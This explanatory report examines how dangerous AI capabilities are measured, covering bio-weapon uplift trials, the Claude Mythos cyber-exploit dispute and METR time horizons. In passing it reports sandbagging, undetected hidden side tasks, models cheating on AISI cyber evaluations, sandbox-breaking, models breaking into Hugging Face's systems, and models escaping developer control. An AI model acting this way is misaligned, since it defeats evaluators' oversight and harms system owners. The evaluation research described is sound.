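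The provision depends heavily on the choice of reference model, which must either have completed the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. An older model may never have had such an assessment, although the company must know it well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Small increases in risk could also add up, since ten releases that were each allowed one point more than the last would add ten points. Requiring a full assessment of newer reference models limits this increase. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or fully assess the model that relied on it.

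The same code contains an absolute standard. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that none of their models has reached, and decide in advance which safeguards each tier requires. The EU system thus uses comparison with the frontier mainly to choose which companies must investigate, which is close to treating a model's rank as a reason to test it first. It then judges what they find against the fixed tiers.

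### Thresholds that companies set in advance

The main AI companies had written fixed thresholds into their own policies before the EU required them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists the policies in force in November 2025, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three cover biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

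Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines the lower one, CB-1, as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can functionally replace the rare expert talent that is the limiting factor in developing novel weapons.

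OpenAI's April 2025 framework draws a similar line between "High" and "Critical" capability. A model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework puts more weight on consequences. A model crosses its threshold if the help it gives people with low or moderate resources adds expected harm on a severe scale, so assessing a model requires estimating how many such people there are and what they would probably do.

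Each of these thresholds requires comparing what people can do with the model to what they could do without it. OpenAI sets that baseline as the tools available in 2021, and the date makes a large difference. Suppose a novice has a 10 per cent chance of completing some task with the tools of 2021, 30 per cent with last year's AI model and 40 per cent with this year's. The new model quadruples the chance of success relative to the 2021 baseline, but raises it by only a third relative to a baseline that includes last year's model. If the baseline moved every year, a series of models could each add a little without any of them crossing the threshold.

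Both comparisons are legitimate. The moving baseline measures how much risk one more release adds, while the fixed one measures how much risk AI has created altogether. In its framework, OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A competitor's release may therefore lead to weaker safeguards even when the threshold was fixed in advance.

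### Tripwires and the hardest practicable tests

A threshold is only useful if someone can find out whether a model has crossed it. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls such a threshold a tripwire. It is part of an "if-then commitment": if a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model.

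He proposes five criteria for a good tripwire. It should be connected to a plausible threat model. The safeguards should be hard enough to build that developers need to prepare them in advance, since developers can add an easy fix at the first sign of risk. Without safeguards, the capability should carry a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. The description should be clear enough to guide the design of a test. Finally, the capability should be one that could emerge fairly soon.

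The third criterion excludes many harmful skills. A model that was very good at fraud, for example, might cause early losses, but banks would then spend more on detecting fraud, perhaps with AI of their own, before the total became catastrophic. Karnofsky ends up with six candidates:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
- helping a state programme with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging weapons of these kinds;
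- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective;
- greatly improving the cyber operations of a state programme with moderate resources;
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws;
- automating AI research or dramatically speeding it up.

None of these thresholds refers to other AI models. Two of them cover biological and chemical weapons but apply to different users, and a model could cross one without crossing the other.

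Karnofsky's main proposal is to pair every tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For the first tripwire, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Such a test would be slow and expensive, so developers could usually run cheaper ones, provided each tests something a model must be able to do to pass the limit eval.

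Suppose that nobody can do the hard task without being able to answer certain basic questions. A model that can't answer them will fail the hard task too, so testing it on the basic questions is enough. If the model does answer them, it may or may not be able to do the hard task, and the basic questions are of little further use. Karnofsky observed in 2024 that most tests were much easier than the real threat. Such tests could reassure people about the models of the time but would stop doing so as models improved.

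If a model passes the limit eval, he thinks developers should assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous capability. The model might still lack it, because conditions outside a laboratory are different, but no practical test would be left to settle the question. Under this rule, some harmless models would get expensive safeguards. But a laxer rule would be hard to defend for harms on this scale, because it would mean waiting for evidence from an attack.

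### Known weapons and novel ones

An attack with a biological weapon generally requires a plan, the right materials, successful laboratory work and a way to cause harm with the result, all without being discovered. Help with one step greatly raises the chance of success only if the attacker would otherwise be likely to fail at that step. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each of three steps and a 5 per cent chance at a fourth. The chance of completing all four is 3.6 per cent. A model that made the three easy steps certain would raise this only to 5 per cent, while one that raised the chance at the hard step to 50 per cent would raise it to 36 per cent.

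Question-and-answer tests are a weak guide to how much a model can help someone with the hard steps. In the Virology Capabilities Test, which researchers at SecureBio and other organisations published in 2025, expert virologists scored about 22 per cent on questions in their own fields, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent. The questions were about practical laboratory problems, so answering them took more than reciting a textbook. But an inexperienced person in a laboratory must also notice that something has gone wrong, describe it correctly to the model and carry out the advice.

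An uplift trial tests people and model together. A good one works roughly like this:

1. The researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers in the threat model, such as novices with a basic scientific education.
2. They choose a safe task that requires similar skills and set the measure of success in advance.
3. They assign people at random to work with the internet alone or with the internet and an AI model, ideally a version without refusals.
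4. Experts mark the results without knowing who had the model.
5. The researchers compare the two groups.

Readers can overestimate how much a model helps if they mistake odds for success rates. CSIS described a study in which novices with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20 per cent of the novices without the model had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54 per cent succeeded with it, which is 2.7 times the success rate.

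Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes a trial that scored written plans. People with only the internet averaged 25 per cent, and people who also had Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, an uplift of about 2.5 times. Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. With the control group at 25 per cent, even a perfect score would have been an uplift of only four times, so no model could have reached five in that trial. Anthropic considered the result close enough to 2.8 times to apply stronger safeguards as a precaution.

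Laboratory trials test whether people can carry out an experiment, not just plan one, but they have their own difficulties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by the research group Active Site, reports the 153-participant trial that CSIS described. Over eight weeks, novices attempted a series of tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Only four of those with AI models (5.2 per cent) completed the core series, compared with five of those with the internet alone (6.6 per cent).

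With so few successes, the trial could have missed a large effect. If AI models doubled the completion rate from 6.6 per cent, a trial of this size would have less than a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

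In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It drew on tests with people and on separate sets of automated tests for each level. The automated tests for CB-2 include designing biological sequences, which is closer to original research than to following a known procedure. Mythos 5.1 led on most of the life-science benchmarks from Anthropic and its partners, so being ahead of other models in biology was not enough to put it over the CB-2 threshold.

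Fable 5.1 is the same model with stricter safeguards, and in early September it was first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It was above one biological threshold and below another, and nobody could have worked out which from its rank. Anthropic released it with the biological safeguards it had already used for the older Fable 5, so the top-ranked model had not brought a new level of biological danger that called for new protection. Fable 5.2 overtook it in November, but Fable 5.1 was still just as able to help with a known weapon.

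CB-1 mostly increases the number of possible attackers, because many more people have a basic technical background than have the training to use expert help. CB-2 would have more effect on the worst harm a capable group could do, because defences such as existing vaccines may not work against something new. A single score for "biological danger" would hide this difference, just as a general ranking hides the difference between coding and biology.

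### Why failing a test is weaker evidence than passing it

A test result depends on elicitation, the effort that testers make to draw out a model's best performance. They can write better prompts, supply tools, allow more computing time or train the model further on similar tasks. A model that succeeds at a hard task under fair conditions clearly has the ability, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers used it badly. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on the games of ARC-AGI-3, then very well when researchers changed only the software around the model.

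Suppose that, before a test, there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous skill. With mediocre elicitation, the test detects the skill in 60 per cent of the models that have it, and wrongly finds it in 5 per cent of those that don't. If the test finds the skill, the chance that the model has it rises to 84 per cent, but if the test doesn't, the chance falls only to 15 per cent. If better elicitation allowed the test to detect the skill in 95 per cent of the models that have it, a negative result would lower the chance to about 2 per cent. Extra effort on elicitation is therefore valuable mostly because it makes negative results more believable.

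A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic found no instances of this when monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, but the model's card describes it as among the most capable Anthropic has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Testers need some evidence that a model was trying before they treat its failure as a sign that it lacks an ability.

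The EU's code sets a minimum standard for this work. It requires testers to match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model, and to give the model the tools it will have in normal use. Testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because refusals can be mistaken for inability. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests, and requires a safety margin when companies compare the results with their risk tiers. The standard is sensible, but 20 days is short compared with the months a determined attacker could spend on the model.

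Passing a test isn't always strong evidence that a model is dangerous, since the test may be much easier than causing the harm. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people. The most informative results are failing an easy test despite strong elicitation, which is reassuring, and passing a very hard one, which is alarming.

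When evidence falls between these extremes, a developer has to decide which mistake it would rather make. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and applied the safeguards this requires, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. This uncertainty is greatest for a model that has just taken first place, because outsiders have had no time to learn how to get the best out of it. The results of tests it fails are therefore the least reliable, and those tests are the most likely to need repeating a few months later.

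## Cyberattack skill and the dispute over Claude Mythos

The ability to attack computers has had more public testing than any other dangerous skill, so it is a good test of the fourth premise, that more intelligence brings a model closer to dangerous skills. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model it had trained, and declined to sell it to the public, largely because of its skill at attacking software. Security companies, academics and a government institute then spent months checking whether the model was as good as Anthropic said.

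Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview could, with little human guidance, find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and in many cases turn them into working attacks. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to a group of partners, mainly organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their programs. The scheme included up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's formal safety policy did not require the restriction, and the company judged that the catastrophic risks it had assessed under that policy remained low. The decision was easier to doubt because it rested on Anthropic's own judgement instead of a threshold fixed in advance.

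The claim covers two skills, finding flaws and exploiting them. A flaw is a mistake in a program that someone could abuse. Exploiting it means using it to gain something, such as control of the computer, and security researchers call the working attack an exploit. An attacker generally needs both skills, while a defender can repair a flaw without writing an exploit. Much of the dispute over Mythos Preview comes from people citing evidence about one skill as if it settled the question about the other.

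### Building working attacks

Anthropic showcased a test on version 147 of the Firefox browser. Testers gave each model 50 kinds of crash that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had discovered, and asked it to build an exploit from them. Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred earlier attempts, while Mythos Preview did it reliably. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* objects that the test used only the browser's JavaScript engine, without the browser's other main defences, and that Mythos Preview had not found the flaws itself. Both points are correct, and Anthropic had stated them in its report. The test therefore didn't measure whether a model could find flaws or attack a fully protected browser. But neither limitation explains why Mythos Preview did so much better than Opus 4.6 at the same task.

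Harder tests soon followed. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, reported Anthropic's results on two new academic benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and on SCONE-bench, which covers programs that hold cryptocurrency. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran the model on two simulated networks called The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. The table combines these results with those in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

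| Test | Measure | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Flaws that led to full control, out of 41 | 21 | 2 for the next-best model, with special software |
| ExploitGym | Flaws exploited within two hours, out of 898 | 157 | 15 for Opus 4.6 |
| SCONE-bench | Simulated money taken | $35 million | About $20 million for the next-best model |
| The Last Ones, early version of Mythos Preview | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 3 | None for Opus 4.6 |
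| The Last Ones, April version | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 6 | 3 for GPT-5.5 |
| Cooling Tower, April version | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 3 | None for any other model |

The ExploitGym comparison favors Mythos Preview, because Opus 4.6 was an older Claude model and one other model in that test could also attack the core of an operating system fairly often. Anthropic itself ran the Claude models on ExploitBench, but the benchmark's developers checked the results and transcripts. AISI's tests are the most independent. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Even the early version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

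These networks had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access. AISI couldn't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. This finding describes something an attacker could do, unlike a lead over another model.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measures Mythos Preview's lead by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a cyber version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since early 2025, the leading models' scores had risen roughly in a straight line. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months), reaching in April 2026 the score predicted for November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

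The two intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the models is uncertain, but both models were probably ahead of the trend. Most of the fifteen benchmarks test building exploits, and only one deals purely with defence. The index is therefore good evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually skilled at building attacks, but it gives much less information about how well the model finds flaws.

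### Why GPT-5.5 looked just as good

Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cybersecurity tests, and that its public release had not led to a catastrophe. One reason for the match is that AISI first tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as GPT-5.5 later did. People who called the models equal were often right about the version they had results for, but the version that Glasswing partners received in April completed the test in 6 of 10 attempts.

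The difference between 6 and 3 successes proves little by itself. If two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The April version's success on Cooling Tower and its results on the newer benchmarks are stronger evidence.

Some tests also couldn't show the difference because both models scored at or near the maximum. AISI has six tasks that it estimates would take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and also the sixth once AISI removed a computing limit.

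Under the formula behind the Epoch index, two models can score almost the same on an easy test and very differently on a harder one. Suppose one model is three units above a test's difficulty and another is five. With a slope of 1, the formula predicts scores of 95 and 99 per cent, a difference that a few faulty questions could erase. On a test four units harder, the same two models would score 27 and 73 per cent. ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out only after Anthropic's announcement, so the early comparisons relied on tests that were too easy.

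GPT-5.5's uneventful release is weak evidence about Mythos Preview because GPT-5.5 was less skilled at building exploits and OpenAI restricted what ordinary customers could do with it. The release shows that the public can use a model of that strength, with those restrictions, for a few weeks without an obvious disaster.

### Small models and a showcased flaw

The best-known challenge to Anthropic's claim concerns finding software flaws. It came from AISLE, a company whose AI system finds and repairs them. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and showed it to small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight recognised a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One of them uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

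The models' results differed sharply on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. Only one of the eight explained the flaw fully, and one more explained most of it. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, assessed the OpenBSD code as secure. A different exercise tested whether models could recognize that some suspicious-looking code was harmless, and several small models did better than most of the large ones. Fort concludes that there is no stable best model for cybersecurity.

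This conclusion is not a serious problem for the fourth premise, because the small models did not do the same job as Mythos Preview. Anthropic asked its model to search a program for flaws, whereas AISLE gave its models the relevant code and some background about it. A model that spots a flaw in a piece of code it is given may still miss that flaw when it has to search the whole program.

The small models also raised many false alarms. After the article appeared, a reader gave one of them the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

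These models were therefore only 1.5 times as likely to report a flaw when it was there as when it wasn't. If 10 of a program's 1,000 functions contained a flaw and the models did as well on all of them as they did in Fort's test, they would report the 10 real flaws along with 660 false ones. The number of false reports would probably be lower in practice, since a repaired function looks more like a flawed one than most code does, but someone would still have to check every report.

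Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a test in which models had to search more code. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and eight attempts per file. The models included Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are far stronger than most of those AISLE tested. None of the 80 attempts produced a fully correct finding. When Semgrep showed the models only the function with the FreeBSD flaw, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each identified the problem in all eight attempts, so much of the difficulty evidently lies in finding the relevant code.

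Semgrep's experiment also has limits. It didn't include Mythos Preview, and eight attempts are few. A model that succeeds once in fifty tries would fail all eight 85 per cent of the time. The software around the model may also have mattered. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a test by another company, Vidoc Security, which ran models inside an open-source coding agent. Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three of Vidoc's runs, although it had missed the flaw in all eight attempts in Semgrep's whole-file test. GPT-5.4 missed it in all three of Vidoc's runs.

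Fort accepts that his experiments don't show small models finding and exploiting a flaw from start to finish. He argues that other software can narrow the search for them beforehand and throw out false alarms afterwards, so many cheap models could cover more code than one expensive model. Semgrep's results partly support this, because models consistently did better when an ordinary program first picked out suspicious parts of the code.

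AISLE has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells such a system and would lose business if customers believed that only Mythos Preview could do the job. Anthropic has the opposite interest. AISLE has used a range of models to find more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 software projects. This shows that a good system can find serious flaws without Mythos Preview, but not that small models are enough.

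The best evidence against a large leap in Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview's scan of the code produced one low-severity flaw and four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model was better than earlier AI tools. Defenders of the model reply that people and AI tools had already checked curl so thoroughly that little was left to find. But AISLE later reported six more confirmed flaws in curl, so Mythos Preview had missed some.

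Other users had a very different experience. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Firefox is a much larger program than curl and offers attackers many more ways in, so both reports can be accurate.

### What the number of flaws can show

In June, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it counted the serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. The total was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. In a later count, it found about 1,550 serious flaws in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly high of about 490 before Anthropic's announcement.

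Better models may not explain the whole increase in flaws found, because spending rose at the same time. Glasswing partners received up to $100 million in credits, OpenAI started a similar programme, and the publicity gave people a reason to look for flaws. The number found is roughly the money spent on searching multiplied by the flaws found per dollar. A fivefold increase could come from five times the spending with no improvement in the models, from the same spending on models that find five times as many flaws per dollar, or from a combination, such as twice the spending and two and a half times as many flaws per dollar.

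The count could also understate an improvement. Organisations often publish a flaw weeks or months after finding it, and each round of repairs leaves fewer easy flaws for the next model. To compare an old and a new model fairly, researchers would give both the same code and budget, then count the confirmed flaws each one found.

Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too. In Epoch's view, the model's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. These advantages probably come partly from its skill at building exploits, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. They could matter a great deal in practice, since people have little time to check reports.

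### The charge that the warning was marketing

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text, but held back the largest version. It warned that people might use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others or send spam. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. When OpenAI released the full model that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Dario Amodei, one of the researchers behind GPT-2, later co-founded Anthropic.

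Sceptics saw the same pattern in Mythos Preview. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI companies' claims, and other commentators cited AISLE's experiment against Anthropic, and curl's lead maintainer dismissed the announcement as a marketing stunt. The Decoder also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing power to serve customers, in which case the warning served as advertising for a model the company could not yet supply.

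The critics are right that a company gains when people believe its product is too powerful to sell, so its word alone deserves little weight. But Anthropic may have restricted the model both because it was short of computing power and because the model was dangerous. The comparison with GPT-2 is also weaker than it seems, because OpenAI's warning depended largely on guesses about what people would do with fluent text, while exploits can be tested directly. AISI, which sells no models, found that Mythos Preview could carry out complete attacks. It later described Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as two of the largest jumps in AI cyber capability it had observed.

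Anthropic's later releases are further evidence that it took the danger seriously. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public but blocked cybersecurity work that could serve attack as well as defence, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains. In November it still blocked the riskiest of this work, and organisations had to apply for direct access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If a lack of computing power had been the only obstacle, the company could have dropped its limits on cybersecurity work once it was able to serve everyone.

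Such blocks annoy paying customers, and a company interested only in publicity would have little reason to keep them in place for months. They don't settle the question, because an exclusive product can also be good business. But Anthropic's fears extended to other companies' models. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) put both Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol far above the earlier trend on its cyber index. In May, Cheng and colleagues had predicted that models as strong as Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. By October, a Chinese model had come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, according to *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026).

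### The general leader was also the cyber leader

The case substantially supports the fourth premise. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview scored well above Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on several popular benchmarks. Someone who picked it for a cybersecurity test because of those scores would have picked the right model.

Anthropic also attributes Mythos Preview's cyber skills to general progress. It said that it had not explicitly trained the model to find and exploit flaws, and that these skills came from improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. It gave a similar explanation for the cyber skills of a later model, Claude Opus 5. However, developers train models heavily on code, so general progress may not produce similar skills in laboratory biology.

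Among newer models, those with greater general ability have mostly also had greater cyber skill. Mythos 5, released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests. Anthropic reports that in September Mythos 5.1 at least matched Mythos 5 and was substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of these tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent of 1,829 already published flaws in one test, while Opus 5.5, without its safeguards, found 81.3 per cent. Fable 5.2, which shares a model with Mythos 5.2, is also ahead of Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

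The gap of 8.3 percentage points means that Mythos 5.2 missed about 190 flaws and Opus 5.5 about 342. Some of the flaws may have appeared in the models' training data, but this problem affects reports from users less. A Mozilla engineer said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled what Mythos 5.1 had achieved in scans of Firefox, even though earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler flaws. A security firm that Anthropic did not name found that one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos 5.2 found had been missed by all the other frontier models it tried. At least one other model had found each of the remaining flaws, so Mythos 5.2 had a real lead but was not needed to find most of them.

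These results don't show that Mythos 5.2 is the best model at cyberattacks, because they compare it only with another Anthropic model. ExploitBench was hard enough to separate the leading models in May, but it no longer was after GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in September.

A model's results also depend on how many tokens it can use and what tools it has. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated networks, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit. AISI also reports on its blog that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to check how a model reached its result before trusting the score.

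The top model, Mythos 5.2, also costs $8 per million input tokens, about 70 times the price of the smallest model in AISLE's test. The smallest model could read far more code for the same money, which might be enough to find a simple flaw if other software filtered out the false alarms. But it would probably be a poor bargain for someone who needed a working exploit, because most models on ExploitBench in May could not build a complete one.

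## Autonomy and the automation of AI research

Skill at attacking computers has risen with general ability, partly because both depend on code. AI research also depends on code, along with mathematics and many experiments, so it is close to what capability rankings already test. Unlike other dangerous skills, skill at AI research can help produce a successor model that is better at cyberattacks, biology and everything else. Even if being good at coding doesn't make a model good at virology, a model that speeds up research can lead to an earlier release of one that is good at both. This is the strongest reason to think that general ability matters for catastrophic risk.

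Whether automating AI research keeps speeding up progress depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose a generation of models takes 12 months to develop and makes research 1.5 times as fast. If the next generation needs 1.3 times as much work, it will take 10.4 months. If it needs 1.7 times as much, it will take 13.6 months, and progress will slow down even though AI is helping.

Loss of control also requires a model that can work for a long time without supervision. A model that has to ask a person what to do every ten minutes can't get far with a plan that the person would reject, while one left alone for a week can make thousands of decisions before anyone looks. Anthropic treats loss of control and automated research as separate threat models. In April 2026 it judged that the first, which concerns autonomous models with access to sensitive systems, already applied to Claude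 Mythos Preview, but that the second did not.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, publishes the best-known measure of how much a model can do alone. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR calculated it from 228 software tasks:

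1. METR writes a task, such as training a classifier, and a program that marks the result.
2. Software engineers attempt the task, typically about four times in all, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29 per cent of the tasks it lacked valid measurements and used an expert's figure instead.
3. Each model attempts the task several times without help.
4. METR fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the human time.
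5. The human time at which the curve passes 50 per cent is the model's horizon.

The curve has this formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a human needs for the task. More able models have a higher a, and b sets how much the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. When p is 50 per cent, the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = a / b. If t is in minutes, a model with a = 6 and b = 0.6 has a horizon of 2¹⁰ minutes, or about 17 hours. The same model reaches 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 3.4 hours or less, and 99 per cent only on tasks of about five minutes or less.

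A horizon of 17 hours therefore doesn't mean that anyone can safely leave the model alone for 17 hours. It also doesn't mean that the model works for that long, because the calculation ignores how much time the model takes. The success rate that matters depends on the threat. A laboratory that can easily check results gains a lot from a model that succeeds half the time. A model trying to escape its developer's control may get caught the first time it fails, so its 99 per cent horizon is more relevant.

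*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks, had often guessed how long people would need for them, and the model could do nearly everything in the suite.

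In November METR added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the interval for Opus 4.6 covers about 13 months of progress. That is far too wide to rank two rival models, but the growth from GPT-4's 4 minutes to days is much larger than the error. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say in the title of METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

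The models did worse when the work required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even in coding, automated tests can pass inadequate work. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers of software projects would not have accepted roughly half of the recent AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

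### Whether each doubling is an equal step

On METR's chart, each equal step on the scale doubles the task length, and progress looks roughly like a straight line. This exponential growth may partly reflect how the designers chose the task lengths. Suppose a suite has tasks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes and so on, and each year's best model can do two more sizes than the previous year's. The horizon would quadruple every year, even though the model gains only two sizes each time, because the designers made each size twice as long as the one before.

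The growth is real despite this objection, because a task that takes a person a week is longer than one that takes an hour, but every doubling may not be an equal gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian used the models' results to estimate how difficult each task is for AI, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential trend itself.

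The same doubt applies to extrapolating the trend in task length. If a week-long task in the suite is mostly a series of short ones, a model that can keep good notes may progress quickly from tasks that take days to tasks that take months. But the next doubling in task length could be the hardest yet if longer projects depend more on choosing what to work on.

### Dividing one slope by another

Anthropic also tracks the rate of progress directly, using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is built from hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It plots the scores of its best models against time and picks one model as a breakpoint. It then fits one straight line to the models before that point and another to those after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means scores have been rising twice as fast since the breakpoint.

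Suppose a developer's models score 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120 at six-month intervals, and a sixth scores 130 four months later. The table shows the ratio for three breakpoints, with the model at each breakpoint included in both lines.

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third model | 10 | 14.1 | 1.4 |
| Fourth model | 10 | 17.4 | 1.7 |
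| Fifth model | 10 | 30 | 3.0 |

Every row uses the same six scores, but a later breakpoint leaves fewer ordinary models to dilute the last jump. If a seventh model came out six months later with a score of 135, the developer would be back to its old pace, and the ratio in the bottom row would fall from 3.0 to 1.7. A high slope ratio right after a big release could therefore mean either a single jump or a lasting acceleration.

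For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind those figures. Progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6. The second result depends on a gap of only two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score had a wide margin of error.

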